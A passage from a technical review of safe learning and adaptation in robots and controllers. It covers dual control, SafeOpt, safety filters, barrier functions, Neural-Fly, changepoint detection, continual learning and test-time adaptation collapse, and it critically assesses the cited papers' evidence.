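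In principle, a designer can find the best compromise by working backwards from the last step, considering every state the machine could be in and everything the controller could know at each step. The number of combinations grows so fast that the method is practical for very few problems. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recounts that Feldbaum ended his series of papers in 1963 by calling approximate methods the most important problem for the immediate future.

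Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, worked through a problem small enough to show what is at stake. The system is

x(k+1) = 0.7·x(k) + b·u(k) + 3.5 + noise

and the controller does not know b, the strength and direction of its own effect. It starts at zero and acts twice. The cost is half the sum of the squared states, plus a small charge for effort.

In one case the controller's best estimate of b is zero, with a variance of 0.5. A push is as likely to do harm as good, so a cautious controller does nothing. It therefore learns nothing about b and does nothing the second time either, while the state drifts to about 3.5 and then 6. Four of the five practical controllers that Bar-Shalom and Tse compared behaved this way, with an average loss of 24.10. The fifth, which accounted for the value of future information, began with a push of 2.40 and had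 a loss of 18.70. They found by simulation that the best first push was 1.67, which gave a loss of 17.60. A push of that size cuts the variance of b from 0.5 to about 0.06, so the controller can choose its second action based on which way it will move the system.

Caution matters more if the controller already has a rough idea of b. With a best guess of −0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, a controller that treated the guess as exact began with a push of 5.30 and had a loss of 17.18. The best first push was 2.46, which gave a loss of 12.50. The smaller push did better because, when b is uncertain, a larger push makes the next state more uncertain.

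In the other six of the seven cases, the probing controller did slightly worse than a controller that allowed for its uncertainty but did not plan to reduce it. In those cases, the simpler controller pushed as part of normal operation and learned about b incidentally. Deliberate probing is therefore worthwhile mainly when normal operation would not reveal the missing information. *An explicit dual control approach for constrained reference tracking* (2022) points out that probing also becomes less valuable as a task nears its end, since there is less time left to use the results.

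In these examples a bad probe only worsens performance. A drone near a wall has a limit that it must never cross, so it may only choose probes that keep it within that limit.

### Safe exploration with confidence bounds

One way to explore safely is to start in a region known to be safe and extend it a little at a time. SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning a controller by experiment, takes this approach. In each experiment, the machine runs with one setting of the controller's parameters and receives a performance score, which must never fall below a threshold. The operator must supply one safe setting to start from, even if it performs poorly.

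The original version of SafeOpt relied on a limit to how steeply the score can change. Suppose a setting is safe if it scores at least 6, the score changes by at most 2 points per unit of the setting, and setting 0 scores 10. Every setting up to 2 units away must then score at least 6, so the machine can safely try setting 2. If that scores 9, every setting up to 3.5 is safe too. The safe set keeps growing until the score at its edge falls to 6.

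Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, replaced the steepness limit with a Gaussian process regression fitted to the scores. Their software treats a setting as safe if its estimated score minus two standard deviations is above the threshold. Among the safe settings, it looks for those that might beat the best one found so far and those that might enlarge the safe set. A setting belongs to the second group if adding its highest plausible score to the data would make new settings qualify as safe. The software then tests the candidate whose score is most uncertain, which is often at the edge of the safe set.

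Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a real quadrotor this way and report no failures during the experiments. However, the threshold applied to a performance score, which is only indirect evidence of stability. They argue that a good score makes stability likely because an unstable controller would usually score far lower over a long enough flight. Even if the statistical model is right, a setting that only just qualifies has about a 2% chance of scoring below the threshold, and a guarantee covering a whole series of experiments needs wider bounds. The search also cannot cross a region of unsafe settings, so it misses any better settings on the other side.

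They count it as an advantage that the method needs no model of the drone, whereas other approaches need a model and a description of its errors accurate enough to guarantee stability. But the Gaussian process also requires an assumption, made in advance, about how smoothly the score varies. If the score in the example above could really change by 5 points per unit, setting 2 might score zero.

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) learn about the machine's dynamics while improving its policy. They define safety by the region of attraction, the set of states from which the machine, under its current policy, returns to its goal without leaving the set. In an earlier paper, *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016) learned this region in simulation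 for a fixed controller.

The method uses a Lyapunov function v that is zero only at the goal. If the policy reduces v from every state where v is at most c, all of those states belong to the region of attraction. Because the learner does not know exactly where an action will lead, it requires even the highest plausible value of v at the next state to be lower than the present value. It then looks for the policy that satisfies this condition for the largest c. It collects data by choosing informative actions that keep the machine inside the region, then refits the model and repeats the search. In an illustrative run, the region reached its full size after 30 measurements.

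A computer can only check a finite grid of states, so the test includes a margin to cover the states between grid points. The wider the grid spacing, the larger the margin. With 200 grid points per variable, a pendulum described by its angle and speed requires 40,000 checks, and a drone with 12 state variables would require about 4 × 10²⁷.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated safe region lies inside the true one at every stage of learning, where the designer chooses the failure probability δ. They also prove that exploration eventually covers everything it can safely reach, in a sense they define. The safety proof assumes that the dynamics have limited steepness, that the model's confidence intervals contain the true dynamics everywhere at once, and that the designer supplies a Lyapunov function and an initial policy that is safe near the goal.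 They used a practical version of the method to train a neural network policy to balance a simulated pendulum, which never fell during learning. Simulation is a much weaker test than a real machine, where the confidence intervals could be wrong.

### Safety filters

A safety filter lets the learner propose any action, then decides whether to allow it. The one-number system from the first section,

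x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

is enough to show how a filter makes that decision. Let the safe set be all states between −1 and 1, and let the disturbance w never exceed 0.1 in size. The state is now 0.8, and the designer knows only that a lies between 0.5 and 1.5.

The largest possible next state is 0.8 × 1.5 + u + 0.1, or 1.3 + u, so u can be at most −0.3. The smallest is 0.8 × 0.5 + u − 0.1, or 0.3 + u, so u must be at least −1.3. If the learner outputs u = 0, the filter replaces it with −0.3, the nearest permitted action.

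Suppose the learner later establishes that a lies between 0.9 and 1.1. By the same calculation, the filter now permits any action from −1.62 to 0.02, including doing nothing. The width of the permitted range has grown from 1 to 1.64. Learning therefore lets the filter permit more actions without reducing safety.

The learner needs informative data to get that far, and excessive caution prevents it from collecting any. It has the value of u and measures the next state, so it can determine a to within 0.1/|x| from one step. At x = 0.8 that is ±0.125, but at x = 0.1 it is ±1, which is wider than the initial range for a. A filter that kept the machine close to zero would therefore prevent persistent excitation.

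**Control barrier functions** limit how fast the machine may approach the boundary of the safe set. The designer chooses a function h, such as h = 1 − |x|, that is positive inside the set and zero on its boundary. The filter requires h to keep at least a fixed fraction of its value at each step. At x = 0.8, h is 0.2. If the fraction is a half, the next h must be at least 0.1, so the next state must stay within 0.9 of zero. With a between 0.5 and 1.5, that narrows the permitted actions to between −1.2 and −0.4. The machine can keep moving toward the boundary, but the distance it may cover in each step shrinks as it gets closer.

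In continuous time, the rule limits how fast h can fall, and the limit is proportional to the current value of h. For many machines this becomes a linear limit on the action, so a small computer can find the nearest permitted action many times a second. Finding a suitable h is difficult because motors have limits. If u cannot exceed 0.5 in size, a machine at x = 1 may drift to 1.1 whatever action it takes, so h = 1 − |x| does not guarantee that a permitted action exists.

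**Reachability analysis** finds the states from which the machine can stay safe with the motors it has. It starts from the full safe set and works backwards. With the motor limit of 0.5 and the original range for a, the worst next state from any positive x under full braking is 1.5x + 0.1 − 0.5. States above 0.93 can leave the safe set in one step, so the analysis removes them. States above 0.89 can then reach the removed part in one step, so it removes them too. Repeating this leaves only the states between −0.8 and 0.8. A machine at 0.9 is within its limits, but it may be at 0.95 after one step and 1.025 after two, even with full braking.

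The one-step filter does not account for this problem. At x = 0.8 it allows u = −0.3, which could take the state to 1, where the motor may be unable to keep it inside. Only full braking is safe in the long run. Once the learner has established that a is at most 1.1, full braking works from every state up to 1, and the whole safe set becomes usable again. For real machines, as Berkenkamp and colleagues note, the guarantee depends on the solution of a partial differential equation that software can only approximate. On a grid, the amount of computation also grows with the number of variables as quickly as in their own method.

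**Robust predictive control** plans a short way ahead and replans at every step, so it doesn't have to calculate the whole set in advance. The controller uses a nominal model, such as a = 1, but keeps the planned path far enough from the limits to allow for any error the real machine might make. *A Risk-Aware Adaptive Robust MPC with Learned Uncertainty Quantification* (Li, 2025) describes the usual version, in which the real state stays inside a tube around the planned path.

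Suppose each action is the planned push minus the current deviation from the plan. In the one-number system, the next deviation is then (a − 1)·x + w. If a is between 0.5 and 1.5, the deviation can reach 0.6, so the planned path must stay within 0.4 of zero. If a is between 0.9 and 1.1, the deviation is at most 0.2, and the planned path can go as far as 0.8 from zero. The designer can also make a predictive controller probe on purpose by rewarding informative actions in the plan, while the tube keeps the machine within its limits. *An explicit dual control approach for constrained reference tracking* describes such a controller.

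### Choosing and checking the bounds

These calculations hold for a between 0.5 and 1.5. If a is 1.8 instead, the filter at x = 0.8 still permits u = −0.3, and the next state is 1.14 without a disturbance and up to 1.24 with one. The machine leaves the safe set even though the filter works as specified.

Every guarantee in this section depends on a bound of this kind, set in advance. SafeOpt relies on a bound on the smoothness of the score. The pendulum's learner relies on a bound on the steepness of its dynamics and on accurate confidence intervals, and filters rely on bounds on the size of disturbances and model errors. Data can narrow a correct bound, but a method that only narrows the bound cannot correct one that excludes the true value.

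Data can at least show that such a bound is wrong. After a step from x = 0.8 with a = 1.8, the observed motion implies that a is at least 1.55 whatever the disturbance was, which contradicts the assumed maximum of 1.5. But by then the machine may already have left the safe set. A machine that stays within a third of a unit of zero might never find the contradiction, because in still air its observations there are consistent with a = 1.5. Finding no contradiction during gentle operation is therefore poor evidence that a bound holds near the limits, and designers need to test it there, with a tether or a person ready to intervene.

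Designers can take a bound from a physical limit, such as the heaviest payload a drone will carry, or from the largest error in earlier tests plus a margin. They can also derive one statistically. Wei (2024), in *Data-Driven Safety-Critical Autonomy in Unknown, Unstructured, and Dynamic Environments*, recorded a ground robot following a path, compared its motion with that of a simple model, and used conformal prediction to turn the differences into upper bounds that should fail no more often than a chosen rate. The planner then used these bounds to set how much room to leave around obstacles.

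Wei tested the robot with and without a flipper, on rubber and foam floors. It drove figure-of-eight laps with obstacles placed in its way, at failure rates from about 18% down to 0.05%. In another trial, six people drove the robot by joystick, with and without software that took over when it predicted a collision. Wei concludes that trials on ground and aerial vehicles support the approach. These trials are more convincing than a simulated pendulum test, but a bound for a failure rate of 0.05% requires at least 1,999 exchangeable samples, and samples from one lap tend to resemble each other. Data from a rubber floor are also weak evidence of how the robot would behave on ice. Some of the recorded errors were outliers caused by a software mistake in handling angles, and Wei notes that these can skew the bound.

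A system can also revise its bounds during operation. Li's controller uses a Gaussian process to search for the combinations of error that would destabilise the machine most, and builds a bound from them. A slower process adjusts an extra margin according to how often the machine has exceeded its limits. The method still requires a known set that contains every possible version of the machine's dynamics, and its guarantee, like the conformal ones, covers only the long-run rate of violations. Li reports reaching the target rate at a lower cost than other predictive controllers, but only in a simulation of an electrical power converter.

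### Adaptation speed as a safety constraint

A correct bound can become wrong if the machine changes. Suppose the learner has established that a lies between 0.9 and 1.1, but wear can change a by up to 0.01 at each step. Without useful new observations, the range widens back to between 0.5 and 1.5 in 40 steps, or 0.8 seconds at 50 updates a second. After 80 steps the range is 1.8 wide, and once it is any wider, no action is certain to be safe at the edge of the safe set.

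The 2017 method of Berkenkamp and colleagues does not allow for wear in the machine. It combines each new confidence interval with all the earlier ones, so an action it has certified as safe stays certified. That is reasonable for a machine that does not change, but on one that wears out, the method would keep treating actions as safe after they had stopped being so.

Whether a changing machine can stay safe therefore depends on how fast it changes compared with how fast the learner can adapt. Two papers from McMaster University turn this comparison into a safety constraint. Both test it on merge-v0, a driving simulation in which a car joins a busy highway while the traffic changes.

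*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes LILAC+, a system that summarises traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise as a context. A simple statistical model forecasts how this context will change. The required adaptation speed is the size of the forecast change divided by the time available. The achievable speed is based on the largest recent change after which the system returned to permitted actions without using its fallback. If the required speed exceeds the achievable speed, LILAC+ tightens its safety limits before the change arrives.

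LILAC+ also adjusts its limits on following distance and closing speed to current and forecast traffic, and it divides a total allowance of safety cost among time steps. With an allowance of 10 for 100 steps, each step gets 0.1 in ordinary conditions and less when the forecast is risky or adaptation looks too slow.

The main test compared LILAC+ with two alternatives under strong changes in traffic, over 30 runs:

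| Method | Steps with a violation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

LILAC+ had about two-thirds fewer violations than fixed constraints and earned 8% less reward. But fixed constraints had already removed 97% of the violations, so most of the benefit came from having constraints. The comparison did not include a stricter set of fixed constraints, which might have matched LILAC+. LILAC+ had slightly less total clearance from other cars than fixed constraints did, which suggests that it did not reduce violations only by keeping farther away.

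The test was also easier than real driving because LILAC+ read the traffic context directly from the simulator, whereas a real car would have to infer it from its sensors. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the constraints may be wrong if the context or the forecast is wrong, especially after an abrupt change of a kind the system has not encountered. The formal guarantee is only that the chosen action satisfies the constraints if a permitted action exists and the filter works correctly. It does not show that the constraints describe what is actually dangerous.

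Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, studies the speed comparison in more detail. One neural network infers the context from recent driving, and another forecasts it ten updates ahead. The distance between the present and forecast contexts measures how much the system will need to adapt. The system compares this distance with a threshold based on changes in training runs after which violations stayed below a target rate over the next 1,000 steps. If the forecast change exceeds the threshold, a shield allows only actions with a lower predicted risk. The system can also subtract a penalty from the reward to discourage risky actions in later learning.

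The threshold is based only on changes that the learner recovered from, so the rule could classify a given size of change as recoverable even if the learner failed after half of all changes of that size. A safer rule would use the smallest change that ever caused a failure, or at least the failure rate at each size.

The results, averaged over ten runs, are the percentage of steps with a violation:

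| Method | 1,000 steps after a switch | Worst 1,000 steps | 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.9 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| Penalty only | 5.6 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| Shield only | 5.1 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Penalty and shield | 4.4 | 5.4 | 4.0 |

Tomashevskiy concludes that the mechanism mainly helps just after conditions change, where the combined method does best. Its margin over the shield alone on that measure is well within the uncertainty, and the shield alone did better on the other two. The traffic also switched with a probability of one half at every step, so the first 1,000 steps after a change would contain about 500 more switches. Comparing the first and last columns therefore cannot separate the period just after a change from calmer driving. Even in the mildest setting tested, each 1,000-step window would contain about ten switches.

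Some of the figures also conflict with the paper's own definitions. For the penalty alone and the shield alone, the first column is larger than the second. This is impossible under those definitions, because the first column is an average over windows of 1,000 steps and the second is the worst such window in each run.

The experiment also lacks a shield with a fixed threshold, so it cannot show how much of the benefit comes from forecasting adaptation speed and how much from blocking risky actions. The paper does not fully report how well the car completed its task, which matters because a car can avoid many violations by driving so cautiously that it hardly ever merges.

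## How can a robot adapt in seconds without losing what it knows?

If a machine changes faster than its learner can adapt, its safety bounds go out of date. Deep neural networks can model effects that are hard to write down as equations, such as turbulent airflow, but training them usually takes a lot of data and computation. A robot that relies on such a network needs a way to adjust it within seconds, preferably without erasing earlier skills.

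### Adapting a few coefficients

*Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons not to update a whole network in flight. A quadrotor's feedback loop runs about 100 times a second, and onboard computers could not retrain a deep network that fast. The changed network might also produce unpredictable outputs that destabilise the drone. Faster chips would help only with the first problem. The Lyapunov proof in the section on stability assumes that the prediction error is proportional to the parameter error, which is not true of a deep network because changing one weight alters the effect of others.

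Neural-Fly trains a network beforehand, freezes it and adapts only a short list of coefficients. It models the force that the drone's ordinary equations leave unexplained as

f ≈ φ(state)·a

The network φ turns the drone's state into a set of features, and the 12 coefficients in the vector a determine how much each feature contributes. The force is linear in a, so the older proof methods apply again. The approach assumes that different winds act through the same features in different proportions.

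To train φ, O'Connell and colleagues flew a drone along random paths for two minutes in each of six steady winds, from still air to 6.1 m/s. Training on these 12 minutes of data took five minutes on a desktop computer. Each training step uses two batches of data from the same wind. The software finds the coefficients that best fit one batch, then changes the network so that they also predict the other batch well. This favours features that work after a quick fit.

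A drone leans into the wind, so its tilt reveals the wind speed. The network φ could therefore learn to recognise the six training winds and memorise the force in each, which would not help in a seventh. To prevent this, a second network predicts the wind from φ's features, and the training penalises φ when those predictions are accurate.

In flight, the software updates the coefficients 50 times a second. For a single coefficient, the rule is

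rate of change of a = −λ·a − P·φ·(φ·a − y)/R + P·φ·s

Here y is the measured unexplained force, s combines the errors in position and velocity, R reflects the measurement noise, and P is the learner's uncertainty about a. The first term is leakage, one of the remedies for drift described earlier. The second corrects the prediction error, in larger steps when P is larger. The third corrects the tracking error. Because the rule uses both errors, control engineers call it composite adaptation. The tracking term cancels the effect of wrong coefficients on the tracking error in the Lyapunov function. Without this term, the estimator could destabilise the loop.

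O'Connell and colleagues prove that the position error shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than the greatest value of

C₁·(model error) + C₂·(measurement noise) + C₃·(λ·|a| + speed at which a changes)

where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants. The proof assumes that the drone obeys the stated equations of motion, that the noise is bounded and that the planned path has bounded derivatives. It does not require persistent excitation. The model error is whatever force the frozen features cannot represent, and nobody knows how large that is in a wind outside the training range. The equations also assume that the drone applies the commanded force immediately, whereas a real quadrotor has to tilt first. Computation and communication alone took 15 to 30 milliseconds. Rohrs and colleagues showed that such unmodelled lags can be dangerous, so the flights are better evidence than the theorem that this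 one was tolerable.

The test flights took place in a wind tunnel, where the drone flew six laps of a figure-of-eight in each wind. Incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI), one of the controllers in the comparison, estimates the unexplained force directly from measured acceleration. The table gives the mean position error in centimetres:

| Controller | Still air | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1 to 10.9 m/s |
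|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear tracking | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 adaptive control | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly, no learned features | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly, features from another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

On average, Neural-Fly reduced the error by 66% compared with the nonlinear controller, 42% compared with L1 adaptive control and 35% compared with INDI. The advantage over INDI was 54% in still air but only 14% at 12.1 m/s, about twice the strongest training wind. The learned features themselves cut the error by 42% in still air and 22% at 12.1 m/s, so they still help outside the training range, but less. Features trained on a different drone of about half the weight worked almost as well, which suggests that they capture something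 general about how quadrotors behave in wind.

Later systems still separate trained features from a few adjustable coefficients, but they update the coefficients differently. *ARCADE* (Yadav, Das and colleagues, 2025) describes several that adjust the last layer of a network by gradient descent. Large steps adapt quickly but can be unstable, while small steps adapt slowly after an abrupt change. Other systems blend a fixed set of pre-trained models, which limits them to conditions between those the models were trained on.

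### Detecting abrupt changes

Neural-Fly's guarantee weakens as the coefficients change faster, and they change abruptly when a drone drops its cargo. ARCADE is designed for such sudden changes. Like Neural-Fly, it freezes a pre-trained network and adapts a linear layer on top, but it uses Bayesian linear regression, which estimates each coefficient and the uncertainty in that estimate. As with the least-squares estimator described earlier, accumulated old data slows its response when the machine changes.

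At every step, ARCADE checks whether a changepoint, an abrupt change in the dynamics, has just occurred. If so, it multiplies the weight of all past data by β², where β is between 0 and 1. Suppose a single coefficient has been learned from a minute of equally informative data at 50 observations a second. Those data have the weight of 3,000 observations, so the estimate needs another minute to move halfway to a new value. With β = 0.1, a changepoint cuts that weight to 30, and the estimate moves halfway in 0.6 seconds.

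The decision depends on how surprising the latest prediction error is. Discounting the past makes the model less certain, so it predicts a wider range of outcomes. Suppose the standard deviation is usually 1 but rises to 3 after a changepoint, and changes have a prior probability of 5%. By Bayes' rule, an error of 1 lowers the probability of a change to about 3%, while an error of 4 raises it to 96%.

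A single large error could also come from a brief gust, so ARCADE keeps several possible histories of changes, each with its own coefficients, and weights their predictions by how well they have fit the data. If the error came from a gust, a history without a changepoint can regain its weight. But the published scoring formula counts each error twice, once in the likelihood of the data and again in the updated probability of a change. In the example above, an error of 3 gives a 49% probability of a change by Bayes' rule but 95% in the score. The system is therefore quicker to discard the past after a large error than its settings imply.

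Yadav and colleagues bound the regret in squared prediction error by an amount of order

log T + κ·ℓ·log T

for T steps, κ changepoints and ℓ features. The comparator knows when the changes happen and uses the best fixed coefficients between them. If changes are rare, this bound grows far more slowly than the √T bounds discussed earlier. But the proof effectively assumes that the true history of changes is among those ARCADE keeps, although the algorithm discards all except the highest-scoring few at every step. The comparator also uses the same frozen features, so regret can be low even if those features describe the changed machine badly. The bound covers prediction, and Yadav and colleagues do not prove that the closed loop is stable.

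The first test of ARCADE used a simulated cart balancing a pole, with a push and a 10% loss of mass every 40 steps. The cumulative prediction error was 24.0 without online updates, 10.3 with updates but no changepoint detection, and 5.8 with both. A later test used a real quadrotor carrying a payload that swung from a cable and was released in flight, with ten trials for each combination of payload and speed. In the hardest condition, 175 g at 2.5 m/s, the root-mean-square tracking error was 26.9 cm with a fixed model, 13.5 cm with updates but no changepoint detection, and 12.0 cm with both.

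About nine-tenths of that improvement therefore came from the other parts of the system. Changepoint detection matters most just after the release, when it helped the drone recover faster, but averaging over a whole flight dilutes this effect. The training data covered payloads from 10 to 200 g, so conditions were familiar both before and after the drop. A broken arm or a bent propeller would be a harder test of the frozen features.

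### Catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity

Both systems retain their features by freezing them. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that frozen features may become unsuitable over a long deployment and suggest updating the network slowly. Slow updates can cause two separate failures.

Catastrophic forgetting is a severe drop in performance on old tasks after a network learns a new one. It happens because the tasks share weights, and training changes any weights that help reduce error on the new task, including those the old tasks need. Loss of plasticity is a decline in the ability to learn anything new. A robot with catastrophic forgetting may adapt quickly to a damaged leg but walk badly once someone repairs the leg. If it has lost plasticity, it may still walk well on intact legs but fail to adapt to the damage.

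*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) measured forgetting in simulated robots that learned by trial and error from a numerical reward. The two-legged HalfCheetah lost or regained a leg every million steps. Forgetting was the drop in its reward between leaving a condition and returning to it, divided by what it had gained through learning. With PPO, a standard learning algorithm, the robot lost 24% of its gains. On the four-legged Ant, the figure was only 2%, but most of the algorithms were still improving near the end of that test, so the robot may not yet have learned much that it could forget.

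The main evidence for loss of plasticity comes from Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They trained networks on long sequences of tasks drawn from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on reinforcement-learning problems. Standard deep-learning methods gradually learned less well, until they did no better than a shallow network. The result held across many variations in the network and the learning algorithm, so a poor choice of settings is an unlikely explanation. A network that adapts well in its first week could therefore adapt badly a year later.

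A network can lose plasticity through dead units. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If training pushes that input below zero for all the data, small changes to the unit's weights no longer affect the output, and gradient descent stops updating them. Dohare and colleagues address this by continually resetting a small fraction of little-used units to random values. This restores the network's ability to learn but doesn't protect old skills.

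Remedies for forgetting can reduce plasticity. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered for an earlier task. It minimises

(loss on the new task) + Σ (λ/2)·Fᵢ·(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ measures its importance to the earlier task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a weight was 0 after the old task, that the loss on the new task is ½(θ − 1)², and that λ is 1. The weight settles at 1/(1 + F). An unimportant weight, with F = 0, moves all the way to 1, while one with F = 100 moves only to about 0.01. Each further task adds a penalty, so if ten earlier tasks each gave the weight an importance of 1 and left it at 0, it would move only to 1/11.

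In Coursey and colleagues' tests, adding EWC to PPO left forgetting on HalfCheetah at 24%. On a simulated robot arm that switched between household tasks, it reduced forgetting from 44% to 37%. Replay, which mixes stored data from old tasks into each update, cut forgetting on HalfCheetah to 17%. But the robot's final reward was only a quarter of what it earned with plain PPO, apparently because old data interfered with learning the current task. Replay also ran out of memory on the other two benchmarks, even on a computer with 256 GB.

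### Do retained skills stay safe?

A robot can remember how to do a task but forget how to do it safely. Coursey and colleagues compared eight algorithms, with five random seeds each, and gave every robot a safety limit. HalfCheetah and Ant had to stay below a maximum speed. The arm had to close a tap, push a button and shut a drawer without tipping a coffee mug that stood in its way. Two of the methods in the table, CPO and CPPO-PID, are designed to meet safety limits but not to prevent forgetting. Safe EWC, one of two methods Coursey and colleagues proposed, subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward and then applies EWC.

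| Method | HalfCheetah forgetting | HalfCheetah safety cost | Arm success | Arm safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 24% | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 24% | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
| CPO | 59% | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID | 24% | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 18% | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

Retaining earlier behaviour did not by itself make the robots safe. Adding EWC to PPO slightly reduced the safety cost on HalfCheetah but raised it by about 20% on Ant. Faster running earns more reward, so a method that preserves rewarding behaviour can also preserve speeding. The arm's average safety cost rose too, but it varied so much between runs that the difference means little.

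Coursey and colleagues' results show a clearer tension between safety and performance than between safety and retention, the tension they describe as fundamental. On HalfCheetah, CPPO-PID forgot no more than PPO, at less than a tenth of the safety cost. Safe EWC had the lowest safety cost on both running robots, but with it the arm completed only 14% of its tasks, and an arm that seldom reaches its target also has fewer chances to knock over a mug on the way.

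The timing of the violations is more worrying than the averages. CPO's safety violations jumped when the arm switched from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug had not changed, and jumped again when the arm later returned to the button. A robot trained this way may be least safe just after a change, when its model is also least accurate.

Two other attempts to build safety into EWC failed. One gave less protection to weights associated with unsafe actions, and its safety costs stayed close to those of PPO with ordinary EWC. The other added the safety cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, and its published results are identical to those of PPO with EWC. Coursey and colleagues suggest that the penalty was too weak, but a simpler explanation is that it had no effect. A recorded cost is a fixed number, so adding it to the loss does not change how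 gradient descent updates the weights.

In the experiments, each algorithm received a signal when the task changed. A real robot would need a detector, which could miss a change or report a false one. The safety limits also applied only on average, like the conformal guarantees described earlier.

### Frozen networks with a growing memory

A robot can also leave all its networks unchanged and store new skills in a separate memory. Skylark Labs, which develops robots for defence and other hazardous work, claims its field-adaptive models do this. The claim comes from the company's own paper, *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (Singh, Pancholi and colleagues, 2026), written with researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley.

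The memory consists of "competence capsules". For a grasp, a capsule holds the path the hand followed, reference points on the object and a code describing the situation. If the object has moved, the software calculates the shift and rotation that line up the stored points with the new ones, then applies them to the path. It stores a new capsule, which the next attempt can start from, when the base network's uncertainty is high, the situation is near the edge of what an existing capsule covers, and sensors indicate that the action succeeded. The system can therefore extend a known skill, but Singh and colleagues do not claim that it can learn an unrelated one.

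New capsules cannot damage the networks' weights. But the memory has a fixed size, so the system merges similar capsules and deletes those it has not used for a long time. So a robot could still lose a skill it rarely needs, such as recovering from an unusual fall.

Singh and colleagues report that learning in the field raised success on individual skills by 13.9 percentage points, from 74.0% to 87.9%. Success on whole tasks rose by only 1.8 to 2.4 points on the five physical platforms, which included a robot arm, a humanoid and a drone. The size of the improvement in the field is uncertain because the paper is inconsistent about how Skylark obtained these figures. According to the captions, the tests before and after learning used the same held-out tasks, but according to the description of the experiments, the physical robots did not repeat those tasks.

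The evidence on retention comes only from simulation, not from the physical robots. After the system learned in five environments in succession, its success in earlier environments had fallen by an average of 0.5 points. The drop was 11.4 points with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. This large difference fits the design, but Skylark ran the comparison itself.

Singh and colleagues also do not report how often the sensors' success check is wrong. If the check passes a failed grasp, the robot stores that grasp as a skill and may start later attempts from it.

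## How far can misleading or hostile input corrupt a learner?

A robot can corrupt its own training data without an attacker by storing a failed grasp as a success. A perception network can likewise treat a wrong prediction as correct during test-time adaptation, because it gets no feedback on its errors and relies only on its own confidence.

### How a network misleads itself

Most test-time adaptation methods minimise entropy, a measure of how unsure a prediction is. If the network gives class i a probability of pᵢ, the entropy is

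H = −Σ pᵢ·log pᵢ

Tent, a method that Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues introduced in 2021, takes a gradient step on each batch of images to lower the average entropy of the network's predictions. With two classes, entropy falls from 0.67 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.1, and to zero for a certain prediction. Tent changes only the scale and shift values in the network's normalisation layers, which keep internal signals within a standard range. The method relies on confident predictions being correct more often than unsure ones.

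Han, Na and Hwang (2025) point out in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* that the objective has a trivial solution, because a network that puts every image in the same class with complete certainty has zero entropy. Researchers call this outcome model collapse.

For example, suppose a network sorts tissue slides into "normal" and "tumour". Let p be the probability it gives to "normal" and z the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), so z is positive when p is above one half. A gradient step that reduces the entropy changes z in proportion to z·p·(1 − p), which has the same sign as z. The update therefore strengthens the network's existing prediction, whether or not it is correct.

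Now suppose the learner can only add one shared shift to all the scores, and every prediction starts at 94% confidence. If the network calls 85% of the slides normal, those predictions together push harder than the tumour predictions on the other 15%, and the shift moves every score towards "normal". As the tumour predictions fall to about 82% confidence, their opposing push grows to 1.4 times its initial strength, but there are too few of them to stop the shift. Their push then fades to nothing as they approach 50%, after which they change to "normal" and push the same way as the rest. If the split starts at 63 to 37, the tumour predictions stop the shift before any of them change.

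Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, found a similar difference in real networks. They trained one network on slides from one hospital and adapted it to slides from two others, and they adapted a second network to photographs with artificial fog. The table gives the share of images in the class that each network came to favour:

| Test | Class | True share | Predicted before adaptation | Predicted after |
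|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides, hospital 4 | normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Slides, hospital 5 | normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100% |
| Photographs, heavy fog | geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

At hospital 4, adaptation brought the predictions closer to the truth, a better result than the simple example would suggest. At hospital 5, the network ended up classifying every slide as normal. Nielen and colleagues explain that the change in the images moves some classes across the network's decision boundary, which adaptation leaves fixed. Entropy minimisation then pulls the mixed group closer together instead of separating it. The network probably confuses fog with steam, which would explain the geysers.

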